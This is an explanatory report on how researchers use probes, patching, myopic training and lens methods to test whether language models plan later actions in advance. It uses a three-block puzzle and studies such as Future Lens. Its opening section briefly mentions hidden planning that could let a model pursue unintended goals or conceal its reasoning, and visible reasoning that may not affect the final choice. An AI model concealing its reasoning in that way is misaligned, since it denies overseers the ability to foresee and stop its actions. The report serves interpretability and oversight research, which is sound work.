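# Do language models settle their next few actions in advance? What hidden states reveal

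## What would it mean for a language model to have settled a later action?

A language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, picks one and adds it to the text. But many tasks people now give these models require several actions in the right order, such as the moves of a puzzle or a series of computer commands. Researchers who study the models' inner workings have therefore asked whether a model settles a later action before writing it.

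The question matters in practice to people who run AI agents (models that act through software tools), who would like to know what an agent is about to do while they can still stop it. Others want to check the reasoning that many models write out before an answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that a model goes on writing after its preference for one answer has become stable, in which case the last part of the visible reasoning may not have affected the choice. How planning works in a network that nobody programmed to plan is also interesting in itself. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) adds the safety concern that hidden planning could let a model pursue unintended goals or conceal its reasoning.

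### How a language model writes

The pieces of text are tokens, each a word or part of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the procedure with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model gives *all* a probability of 0.44 as the next word, *the* a probability of 0.33, and other words smaller probabilities. The program then samples, using a random number to pick a word according to these probabilities, so *all* is picked most often but not always. The program adds the chosen word to the text, and the model uses the extended text to compute new probabilities for the word after it.

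Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network built from a stack of layers. (Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 26.) The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer then revises the vector at every position in the text. A hidden state is the vector that the transformer holds for one token position after a given layer. Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, write the revision as a sum:

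hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information only from the hidden states at the current position and all earlier ones, while the feed-forward part works on each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

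This arrangement allows a model to prepare for later tokens. The network may compute something at one position that doesn't help predict the next token, and attention can retrieve the result many tokens later. But the architecture doesn't require this. The prompt stays readable throughout, so a model can just as well put off a decision and go back to the prompt when the decision is needed.

### Three blocks and four actions

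A toy puzzle makes the difference concrete. A red, a blue and a yellow block stand side by side on a table. The goal is a tower with yellow at the bottom, blue in the middle and red on top. The player may move one block at a time and may not lift a block that has another on top of it. If picking up and stacking count as separate actions, the shortest plan has four:

1. pick up blue
2. stack on yellow
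3. pick up red
4. stack on blue

The order of the moves matters because a player who starts by putting red on blue traps the blue block and must undo that move before building the tower.

Men and colleagues, who studied a larger version of this puzzle, call a model greedy if it considers only the next action and look-ahead if it also considers the actions after that. A greedy model could solve the three-block puzzle by always picking up the lowest block of the goal tower that is not yet in place. At the start, that block is blue. Once blue is on yellow, it is red. The greedy model does not need to determine that red comes third until it reaches the third action. A look-ahead model does this earlier, so its hidden states already contain the information that red follows while it is writing "pick up blue".

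Both models write the same four lines, and so would a model that had been trained on the puzzle and reproduced the solution. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, makes the general point with an agent at a junction. An observer who sees it turn left cannot tell whether it compared two routes, repeated a stored response or followed a local rule. Seeing more correct choices of the same kind would not help the observer distinguish these processes, because each can produce them.

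There is some evidence that real models differ in this way. In an earlier study, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. Internal signals for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, and when the researchers suppressed the one for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". Nainani and colleagues gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, which also produced a rhyme, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no internal feature that both encoded the rhyme in advance and shaped the words leading up to it. The features that favoured "habit" had an effect only at the final word. Nainani and colleagues call this improvisation.

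### Counting how far ahead

Researchers train a probe to find out what information a language model's hidden states contain. A probe is a small model that predicts some property, here a later action, from the hidden states while the language model's weights stay fixed. The horizon is the largest number of steps ahead at which a probe still predicts the action better than a stated baseline.

Studies measure horizons in different units, including tokens, moves, reasoning steps and story events. In the four-line plan, the choice of red comes two actions after the choice of blue, which is also six words later, or one move later if picking up and stacking count as a single move. A horizon of six in one unit is therefore little guide to a horizon of six in another.

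Even with the unit fixed, the figure depends on the text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the token eight places ahead in general text, and the probes did no better than a guess from overall word frequencies. In rhyming couplets, the closing word came on average eight tokens after the line break, and probes at the line break predicted it far better. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the first line of a couplet narrows down the closing word for any reader, but it does show that a given model has no single look-ahead distance in tokens. The figure also depends on the study's design. Nainani and colleagues object that earlier studies assumed a fixed planning horizon, and a study that probes only up to five steps ahead cannot detect planning beyond that.

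### Decodable, used, settled

Saying that a model is "planning" or "deciding in advance" can mean several things, each of which needs quite different evidence. This report distinguishes them with the terms *decodable*, *used* and *settled*, ordered from weakest to strongest. The scale is specific to this report. Published work draws other distinctions, though Ma and Rui draw one similar to the lower part of the scale when they separate "planning-compatible" hidden states from "causally active" ones.

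A later action is decodable if a probe predicts it from hidden states better than the stated baseline does. Suppose a probe reads the hidden state just before the model writes "blue" in the first action and predicts which block the model will pick up third. If every puzzle in the test asks for a three-block tower, someone who knows only that blue moves first will guess the third action correctly half the time, because the top block must be red or yellow. A probe that is right half the time does no better than this baseline. A predictor that sees the whole prompt is a stricter baseline, because the prompt describes the goal. If the probe doesn't beat the baseline, the claim of decodability fails only for that probe and those hidden states. Sion warns that a failed attempt at decoding does not show that the information is absent from the model, because the method may have been too weak or the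 researcher may have looked in the wrong place.

For a later action to count as used, changing the information in the hidden state must change the action in the predicted way. The three-block puzzle allows a neat test. Turn the goal upside down, so that the tower has red at the bottom and yellow on top. The correct plan still begins with "pick up blue", but it continues with "stack on red" and "pick up yellow". A researcher can record the hidden state just before "blue" in this reversed puzzle and put it in the same place in the original one, a technique known as activation patching. If the model relies on what that hidden state carries about the rest of the plan, it should now go on to stack blue on red and pick up yellow. If it carries on with the original plan, the claim of use fails at that location. (A positive result would still leave open whether the transplanted state held the third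 action itself or only the reversed goal.)

Models sometimes carry decodable information that they don't use. Ma and Rui tested this on couplets by swapping the hidden state at the line break for one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the swap at the most effective layer moved 63% of completions to the other rhyme, with a wide uncertainty range of 48% to 78% because the test used five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the swap had almost no effect, even though probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in those models too. Those two models used information from the last word of the first line instead.

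Results differ in simpler cases, such as the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on a noun the model has not yet written. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes steering, in which researchers add a direction to the hidden states during generation, here one that favoured a particular noun. In all 23 models tested, steering towards a noun that begins with a consonant made "a" more frequent and "an" less frequent, so a disposition towards a later word changed an earlier one.

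Calling a later action *settled* is the strongest claim, because it requires that the action is decodable and used, and that what the model computes or writes in between seldom alters it. A researcher can refute the claim by letting the model continue many times from the same point and showing that it often takes a different action. "Seldom" needs a numerical threshold, which is partly a matter of choice. Zhang and colleagues, who study answers to yes-or-no questions, date a model's commitment from the point at which its probabilities favour the eventual answer by at least 88%, provided the other answer does not become more likely before the model answers. Their criterion requires stability but not use, so meeting it does not show that an answer is settled in the sense used here.

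Settling a later action in advance doesn't necessarily make a model a better planner. Suppose a model plans from the start to write "pick up red" as its third action, but mistakenly writes "stack on red" as its second. Blue is now on the wrong block, so the right third action is to pick blue up again. A model that revises its plan here is a better planner than one that doesn't, though its third action was to that extent less settled.

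### Why sampling matters

A token is selected by a random draw after the last layer, so a hidden state computed before the draw can contain the odds but not the result. For example, a model may represent "pick up red" as the likely third action, with a probability of four in five, without being bound to it. It may also represent several options at once. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested this second possibility with path-finding problems that had two correct routes and one decoy. It examined whether the hidden states before the answer carried more information about the correct route that the model did not write than about the decoy. Sion cites the work as evidence that valid but unused continuations leave a trace in the hidden states.

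A single sampled token can also change everything after it. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that has to name the British head of state and first writes the current year. If it writes 2021, it will answer Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, it will answer King Charles. They resampled answers from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, starting at one token after another, and found many such forks, some of them at punctuation marks. They suggest that forks in such unlikely places may mean the model in effect decides the outcome as it samples each token. That seems plausible, but a random token could also divert a model from a plan it already had.

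Sampling often leaves the outcome open. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) drew ten responses to each prompt from four models that write out their reasoning. They recorded which of two outcomes each response produced, such as complying with a request or refusing it. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced both outcomes. Ten draws will miss many of the rarer outcomes, so the true shares are probably higher. In one case, the model complied in seven of ten continuations when the reasoning opened with "Okay, so I need to" and in four of ten when it opened with "Alright, so I need to". With so few continuations, that difference could be luck.

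Researchers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. This is unrelated to greedy planning, since both look-ahead models and greedy planners can run with either greedy decoding or sampling. Greedy decoding makes experiments easy to repeat, but the prompt then determines the whole output, and restarting from any point along the way reproduces the same ending. Zhang and colleagues point out that this constant ending is a consequence of determinism, not a sign of early commitment. The greedy planner in the block puzzle would pick up red third on every run, even though it had worked out nothing about red when it began. To test whether the third action is settled, a researcher has to sample the continuations or deliberately change something along the way.

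## Why would training on the next token produce information about later steps?

To train a language model, developers run it on existing text and, at every position, compare its probabilities with the token that comes next. The standard method scores only this next-token prediction, though some developers train models to predict several tokens at once. It is therefore not obvious why a hidden state should carry information about later steps, such as an action several lines ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two possible reasons, pre-caching and breadcrumbs, and proposes a way to measure pre-caching.

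### How a later error changes an earlier computation

The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the sum over all positions:

total loss = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

Here ℓᵢ is the loss for the token that follows position i. Training computes the gradient of this sum, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the total, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total.

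The loss at a position depends on more than the computation at that position, because attention also reads the earlier hidden states. A change to the hidden state at position 3 can therefore raise or lower the loss at positions 4, 5 and beyond. Wu and colleagues split the gradient to show this:

total gradient = sum, over all pairs i ≤ j, of the gradient of ℓⱼ with respect to the weights as used at position i

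A text with three positions gives six terms. Three have i = j and train the computation at a position to improve that position's own prediction. The other three link position 1 to the losses at positions 2 and 3, and position 2 to the loss at position 3, so they train the computation at an earlier position to lower a later loss. Wu and colleagues call these off-diagonal terms because they lie off the diagonal in a table of i against j.

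Off-diagonal terms, the gradients from later losses to earlier computation, can favour a computation that makes the current prediction worse. Suppose that working out a later action early raises the probability of the correct token at that later step from 0.5 to 0.9, but lowers the probability of the correct token at the current step from 0.9 to 0.85. The later loss falls by 0.59 and the current loss rises by only 0.06, so training favours the change.

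Pre-caching means computing something at one position because it will help at later positions, even if this makes the current prediction worse. The rival account, breadcrumbs, is that information computed for the current prediction also happens to help with later ones. If breadcrumbs is the full explanation, a model could do almost as well when trained without the off-diagonal gradient terms, which adjust the computation at one position to improve predictions at later positions.

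### One fact that serves two actions

The three-block puzzle contains a clear example of a breadcrumb. Suppose the model has written "pick up blue" and "stack on", and must name a block next. To write "yellow", it must use the fact that yellow is at the bottom of the goal tower. That fact also determines the third action, because blue is in the middle, so red must be on top and is the next block to pick up. A probe on this hidden state could predict "red" every time, even though the model has computed nothing specifically for the third action.

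The case is less clear one action earlier, just before "blue", because predicting that action only requires the information that blue belongs in the middle. If a probe can already read "red" here, the model may have computed the third action in advance for later use. But it may also have found the middle block by listing the whole tower from bottom to top, which would make the position of red a by-product.

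A probe cannot distinguish these two cases, because its accuracy depends on the hidden state, not on how training produced it. *PARASCOPES* (Pochinkov, Volkova et al., 2025) acknowledges this limit, defining planning as the decodability of later content and leaving the mechanism open.

Changing the hidden state doesn't settle the matter either, because a model can use a breadcrumb. For example, altering the fact "yellow is at the bottom" should change both the second and the third action. Nainani and colleagues found a real case of this in Gemma-2-2B, using a program that sorts pairs by their second element. A feature that favoured a later token, "1", also helped to produce a comma several tokens before it. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead. They count this as planning because the feature shaped the tokens in between. Their criterion would exclude a result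 that the model works out early but uses only when it produces the later token, although that is the purest form of pre-caching.

### Training without the signal from later losses

Wu and colleagues therefore compared models trained in different ways. In myopic training, the off-diagonal terms are missing. Later positions can still read earlier hidden states through attention, as in an ordinary transformer. But when the training program works backwards from a loss, it treats the hidden states at earlier positions as fixed and does not adjust the computation that produced them. Training then does not reward computing something at one position that only a later position needs. Any information in the earlier hidden states that is useful at a later position must be there for another reason.

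The myopia gap is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary model. A large gap means pre-caching helps with the task. A small gap is harder to interpret, because a myopic model loses the prepared information but can use all its computation for the current token. If these effects were both large and nearly equal, the gap would be small even though the ordinary model did a lot of pre-caching.

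To check for this, Wu and colleagues measured a second quantity, the local myopia bonus. They froze an ordinary model and trained another network to make the current prediction from the frozen model's earlier hidden states. This network benefits from any preparation in those states without having to prepare for later tokens itself. If it predicts much better than the ordinary model, then preparing for later tokens was greatly reducing the ordinary model's accuracy on the current one.

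### Tasks that need preparation

Wu and colleagues tested whether transformers can learn pre-caching by building an artificial task that is hard without it. At each of 64 positions, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, the correct output is x. If it is on, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers. An efficient solution computes and stores sin(10x) as each number arrives, then adds up the ten preceding values when the switch is on. Computing sin(10x) doesn't help with the output at the current position, only with later ones. Without the stored values, the network has to compute ten sines at once in a single layer.

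Only the ordinary models learned the task. Their error was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the switch was on, while the myopic models' error was between 0.97 and 1.26. A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.26. Even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so that about nine in ten of the stored sines were never needed, the ordinary model did far better. Linear probes found sin(10x) in its hidden states after the first layer. The probes could not have computed the sine themselves, because x has almost no linear relationship with sin(10x).

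The same difference appeared in multiplication. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit number, an ordinary model was right 99% of the time and a myopic one 26%. In another test, with numbers of up to five digits, Wu and colleagues padded the inputs with extra zeros. With the padding, the ordinary model improved to 99% on the longest products, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5%. The zeros contain no information and are trivial to predict, so the ordinary model was probably using those positions for calculation.

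*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a similar result with tokens instead of numbers. The task was to find which token had most often followed "A" in a random sequence. This requires a network to record at each position whether the preceding token was "A", although doing so doesn't help it predict the next random token. Ordinary two-layer models were about 99% accurate and myopic ones 76%.

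### Ordinary text

These tasks show that training can produce pre-caching, but ordinary text may seldom demand it. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a 2019 design from OpenAI with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Trained only for the current prediction, with hidden states from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
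| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on (geometric) average. It still kept 94% of the improvement that comes from access to earlier positions. The local myopia bonus is only 0.02, so the ordinary model lost very little accuracy on the current token, and the small gap is not the result of two large effects offsetting each other. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a passage, where there is little earlier computation to draw on, and fell behind as the text went on. Passages of 64 tokens leave little room for long-range preparation, so longer ones might have given a larger gap.

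They then turned to Pythia, a family of openly available models, and tested sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with size, and they judged pre-caching to be no longer negligible in the largest model. This part of the evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 result. Training the larger models from scratch would have taken more data than they used, so they started from finished models and continued with either ordinary or myopic training. A finished model may already depend on pre-caching, and the gap then partly reflects how well it adjusts to myopic training in a short run. (Whether larger models also act more on the future information in their hidden states is a separate question.)

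As of 2024, the evidence came from models that are small by current standards, and it left open how much the result depends on the text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that information about later tokens faded steadily with distance in models trained on an artificial grammar, but stayed comparatively high in models trained on long path-finding problems. Rofin and colleagues found a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues had, in a much smaller model. Their four-layer networks, trained on simple children's stories, had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because the texts differ and the story models were trained for only 1,000 steps, but the result counts against the idea that small models benefit little from pre-caching.

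### Does preparation compete with prediction?

If one hidden state has to serve both the current prediction and later ones, the two jobs may interfere with each other. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested this with a transformer that takes two steps for every token. One step reads the token and stores information for later positions. The other predicts the next token, and later positions can't access its state after 64 tokens. Compared with a standard transformer, this lowered the loss by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.68 billion.

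A control experiment suggests that the widening difference does not support the trend in Pythia. Monea and colleagues also trained a version that takes the extra step without separating the two jobs. At 1.68 billion parameters, this version achieved 0.048 of the 0.068 improvement. Separating the jobs added the remaining 0.02, and it added about the same amount at all five sizes they tested. So the two jobs do seem to compete, but only slightly, and in these experiments the competition did not grow with model size. Most of the results come from single training runs, though a check with three runs at one size confirmed the difference.

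### A third source of information about later steps

Besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, information about later steps can come from what Rofin and colleagues call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position can also run where it has no use. In the block puzzle, the weights that identify the bottom block when the model must write "stack on yellow" are also applied one action earlier, just before "blue", and may identify the bottom block there too. A probe could then read "red" from that earlier hidden state, even though the information neither helped the current prediction nor arose as preparation for a later one. Myopic training doesn't prevent this, because it blocks only the training signals that pass backwards through attention.

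Rofin and colleagues found signs of circuit sharing in a single small network trained on the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, yet probes could still recover their contents, though less well than those of other squares. The researchers traced the gradient throughout training to estimate how much each source had contributed. For the squares that don't affect the next legal moves, the contribution from predicting the next move was indistinguishable from zero. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, and the estimate for sharing was higher.

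Rofin and colleagues also examined a fully trained language model, Gemma 2 2B. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into thousands of features, they switched off one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on the tokens after it. They then trained a linear decoder to predict tokens up to five places ahead and checked which features it relied on. Features with mostly delayed effects contributed less to the decoder than features with mostly immediate effects. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

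The result is good evidence about what such a decoder can extract from hidden states on ordinary text. It is weaker evidence that Gemma does little pre-caching, because information prepared for later steps need not look like a prediction of a later token. In Wu and colleagues' artificial task, the network stored sines that it used to compute later outputs, and a decoder trained only to predict those outputs could easily have missed them.

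## How is a future decision read from a hidden state?

Researchers look for information about later steps by training a probe on recorded hidden states, whatever the source of that information. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the simplest kind of probe as a way to study the role of individual layers in a neural network.

### From recorded runs to a trained probe

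For the block puzzle, the procedure has six steps:

1. Give the language model many different puzzles, let it write a plan for each, and store its hidden states.
2. Choose a layer and a token position, such as layer 20 at the last token before the name of the first block.
3. Choose a distance k and label each stored hidden state with the action the model took k steps later. With k = 2, a hidden state from the first action gets the third action as its label.
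4. Train a probe on most of the puzzles.
5. Test the probe on the remaining puzzles.
6. Repeat with a new probe for every other distance, layer and position of interest.

The test set must contain only puzzles the probe was not trained on. If hidden states from one puzzle appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can do well by recognising the puzzle and reproducing its solution.

Ma and Rui followed this procedure in their test on general text, treating tokens as the actions. They had each model continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and used 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. They trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and distance. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a longer series of 20 independent probes, one for each token from 1 to 20 places ahead in children's stories.

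The number of test cases depends on the task as well as the number of texts. Ma and Rui's 200 test passages provided about 21,000 token positions, so the error margin on the accuracy was about half a percentage point. The true margin is somewhat wider because neighbouring tokens in a passage are not independent. Their 200 test couplets provided only one closing word each, so an accuracy of 50% would have a margin of about seven points.

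### A linear probe worked by hand

A linear probe gives each possible action a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state plus a constant. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights with one row per action, and b holds the constants. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

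Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the hidden state just before the model writes "blue" in its first action is (1, 2, −1), and the probe has to predict the third action. Training has produced these weights and constants:

| Possible third action | Weights | Constant | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up red | 0.5, 1, 0 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
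| pick up blue | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.24 |
| pick up yellow | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The score for red is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) − 0.5 = 2. The three scores give e² = 7.39, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of red is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. The probe therefore predicts "pick up red".

The probe is trained with the same loss as a language model, but with the correct label in place of the correct next token. If the model later picked up red, the loss is 0.41. A training step raises the weights that contributed to red's score and lowers the others in proportion to the error. One step of size 0.1 on this example would raise the probability of red from 0.67 to 0.74. The probe is trained on thousands of labelled hidden states, so it keeps only adjustments that help across many puzzles.

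### Adding a second layer

Some information is present in a hidden state but out of reach for a linear probe. Suppose two of its numbers are always either 1 or −1, and the model picks up red third when they are equal and yellow when they differ. No weighted sum of the two numbers separates these cases. A two-layer probe can separate them, because it computes a set of intermediate values before the final scores. Men and colleagues write it as:

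probabilities = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h))

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. In this example, the intermediate values could be ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and ReLU(−h₁ − h₂). Their sum is 2 when h₁ and h₂ are equal and 0 when they differ, so it can distinguish red from yellow.

The choice of probe can greatly change the result. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to decode what occupied each square of an 11-by-11 grid from the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model. A linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a two-layer probe 75.7%. Men and colleagues, however, found the same trend across layers with both kinds of probe when they decoded the positions of blocks, and concluded that their models store those positions linearly.

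Higher accuracy from the two-layer probe is harder to interpret, though. In the example with red and yellow, the probe compares the two numbers itself, and the language model may never do so. Pochinkov and colleagues warn that a sufficiently complex probe may infer a plan that the model doesn't have. Researchers test for this with control tasks, which measure how well the same probe can learn arbitrary labels.

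### The logit lens

The logit lens reads a hidden state without training a probe. To turn the last layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities, a transformer multiplies it by an output matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and applies softmax to the resulting scores (logits). The logit lens applies the same matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer:

probabilities = softmax(output matrix × hidden state after a middle layer)

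The logit lens is in effect a linear probe that uses the model's own output weights. It shows which token the model would favour if the remaining layers left the hidden state unchanged.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method failed to produce plausible predictions for two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. One difficulty is that a model may represent the same feature differently in different layers, while the output matrix fits only the last layer. The tuned lens therefore adds a trained linear correction for each layer.

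Men and colleagues used the logit lens to find where a model retrieves the block it is about to name. They applied the output matrix separately to the attention output, the feed-forward output and the full hidden state at each layer, and counted how often the top token matched the model's final choice. In the middle layers, the attention output matched more often than the feed-forward output, and the answer read from the hidden state became stable between about the 15th and the 20th layer. The output matrix is built to predict the next token, so this result concerns the current action. A later action shows up only if its name already scores highly as an output token.

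Nainani and colleagues adapted the idea by applying Gemma-2-2B's output matrix to individual features of its internal signals instead of whole hidden states. They looked for features whose top-ranked tokens included one that the model wrote later. In one programming task, a feature active at the word "find" in the prompt had "2" among its top ten tokens, and the model wrote that "2" in a formula more than 160 tokens later. Because a program contains many tokens, some matches will be coincidences. The suppression test described earlier helps rule these out. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, keep the model's output matrix but put a small trained network in front of it to predict later tokens.

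### *Future Lens*

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which Pochinkov and colleagues credit with pioneering the decoding of future tokens, measured how well a single hidden state predicts the next four tokens a model will write. The study used text from the Pile and GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. It sampled 100,000 token positions for training and another 1,000 for testing. It kept only positions where GPT-J correctly predicted the next token, which probably made the text after them more predictable than average.

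Pal and colleagues use the example prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which GPT-J continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" must contain information about "New", because the model writes that word next. They tried four ways of finding out whether the same hidden state also reveals "York" and "City".

The most direct method was a linear probe that gives a score to each of the 50,400 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. Since the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the probe has about 206 million weights, a lot to fit with 100,000 examples. A second linear method needs only about 17 million weights. It predicts the last-layer hidden state one or more positions later, and GPT-J's own output matrix converts that prediction into a token. For example, it would use the hidden state at "in" to predict the last-layer hidden state at "New", which the output matrix would convert into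 "York".

The other two methods transplant the hidden state into an unrelated text. In the fixed-prompt method, the researchers give GPT-J a generic phrase such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" and replace the hidden state at its last token with the one from "in", at the same layer. If the model then continues with "New York City", the information must have come from the transplanted hidden state, because nothing in the generic phrase suggests New York.

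A failure with a fixed prompt might mean only that the phrase was badly chosen, so Pal and colleagues also trained a prompt for each layer. A learned prompt consists of ten vectors that replace words but need not match any real ones. Training leaves GPT-J unchanged and adjusts only these vectors, to make the probabilities after the transplant as close as possible to those in the original text. The main version was trained to recover the token two places ahead. It also worked well at other distances, but prompts trained for the other distances did badly at two.

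Two tokens ahead, the learned prompt was right just over 48% of the time at the best layer. A bigram model, which uses only counts of which token follows which, was right 20.1% of the time. Pal and colleagues give accuracies for short and long tokens, which imply about 25% for each linear method at layer 14 and about 20% for the fixed prompts. Four tokens ahead, the learned prompt was still right 46.9% of the time and the best fixed prompt 36.5%, but the linear methods fell to around 15%.

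The small decline for the learned prompt is less impressive than it looks, because both prompt methods receive the actual tokens in between, as well as the transplanted hidden state, when predicting a token several places ahead. When predicting "City", for example, GPT-J has already been given "New York". The bigram model is therefore a reasonable comparison at two tokens ahead, since it also relies on the preceding token, but Pal and colleagues had no equivalent baseline for three or four. The linear methods receive only the hidden state, so their 15% is a better guide to what a single hidden state reveals four tokens ahead, at least to a linear method.

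The learned prompt is also a much more powerful decoder than a linear probe. After a transplant at layer 14, half of GPT-J's layers remain, and they can compute a continuation that the hidden state didn't contain. A hidden state transplanted near the last layer has few layers left to process it, which may help explain why accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle layers, while accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer.

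Accuracy depended strongly on GPT-J's confidence about the next token. Two tokens ahead, predictions from the learned prompt were right 26% of the time when that confidence was below 30%, and 95% when it was above 90%. Accuracy on names of several tokens was no higher than on other text (44%, 42% and 37% at two, three and four tokens ahead), so long names don't explain the overall result.

Pal and colleagues turned the method into a visual tool that shows the four tokens decoded from every hidden state. For the text "Marty McFly from", the hidden states at "from" decoded to places such as Australia and Boston in many of the earlier layers, and to "Back to the Future" at layer 25. All of these results come from one model and almost entirely from English text, and Pal and colleagues looked no more than four tokens ahead.

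### Whose action is the label?

In free text, the natural label is whatever the model wrote. In a puzzle, the label can instead be the best move, which a planning program can compute at every step. The two labels differ whenever the model makes a mistake. If it stacks red on yellow when it should have stacked blue, a probe trained on optimal plans is scored as correct for predicting blue. Such a probe tests whether the hidden states contain the solution, not whether they reveal what the model is about to do.

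Men and colleagues took their labels from optimal plans, which can differ from the moves a model makes. They avoided most of these mismatches by using test puzzles with only one optimal solution and probing 400 that the model had solved correctly. They also supplied the correct earlier moves at every step, so an early mistake could not lead the model away from the labelled plan. Arghal and colleagues instead labelled hidden states with the moves their agent actually made, right or wrong.

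However, if the data includes only successful runs and every puzzle has one solution, the prompt fully determines the later actions. The probe then has no examples in which the model's action differs from the correct one, so a good result doesn't show which of the two it is predicting. Keeping only successful runs also removes the failures, which would most interest anyone who wants to stop an agent before it makes a mistake. The two models that Men and colleagues trained completed only 61% and 63% of the hardest six-block puzzles, so the selection removed more than a third of the runs on those puzzles.

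Including failed runs makes the labels noisier. An agent that is lost may move back and forth almost at random, and no probe could predict those moves far ahead. If accuracy drops when failed runs are added, the agent may have had no plan in those runs, or it may have had one that the probe failed to read. Reporting successful and failed runs separately would at least show where the drop occurs.

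### What counts as a correct prediction

The most common measure is single-step accuracy, the share of test cases in which the probe correctly predicts the action k steps ahead, calculated separately for each k. A stricter measure is prefix accuracy, the share of runs in which the first N predicted actions are all correct. Arghal and colleagues use prefix accuracy to evaluate their decoder of ten-move plans in a grid.

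Prefix accuracy depends on how errors are spread across runs as well as on single-step accuracy. Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time at each of the first four actions. If its errors are independent, all four predictions are right in about 41% of runs (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the errors all fall in the same runs, the figure is 80%, and if no two errors fall in the same run, it is 20%. Prefix accuracy is the more useful measure for an observer who needs to know the whole sequence. For someone who only wants to know whether the fourth action will delete a file, single-step accuracy at that distance is more useful.

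When the vocabulary is large, researchers often accept near misses. Ma and Rui's top-5 measure counts a prediction as correct if the right token is among the probe's five most likely tokens. For couplets they also report rhyme accuracy, which accepts any word that rhymes, such as "light" when the model ends its line with "night". Rhyme accuracy is a sensible test of whether a hidden state contains the rhyme, but it doesn't show that the model has chosen the word.

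### Choosing the best layer

A study that trains a probe on every layer usually reports the best one, which can inflate the result. If a model has 32 layers and every probe has a true accuracy of 50%, chance alone will move each accuracy measured on 80 test puzzles up or down by about 6 points. If the 32 errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would be about 62% on average. Errors in neighbouring layers tend to be correlated, which makes the real inflation smaller, but searching over token positions as well increases it.

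The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of puzzles and measure its accuracy on another. Men and colleagues divided their 400 puzzles into a training set and a test set of about 80, and reported maximum accuracies. Unless they chose the maximum on other data, those figures are somewhat too high. Ma and Rui's comparison of model sizes has a similar weakness, because they used the same 200 couplets to pick the layer with the largest gap between two positions and to measure that gap. Xu and colleagues and Arghal and colleagues both set aside a third group of problems besides the training and test sets.

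### Simple baselines

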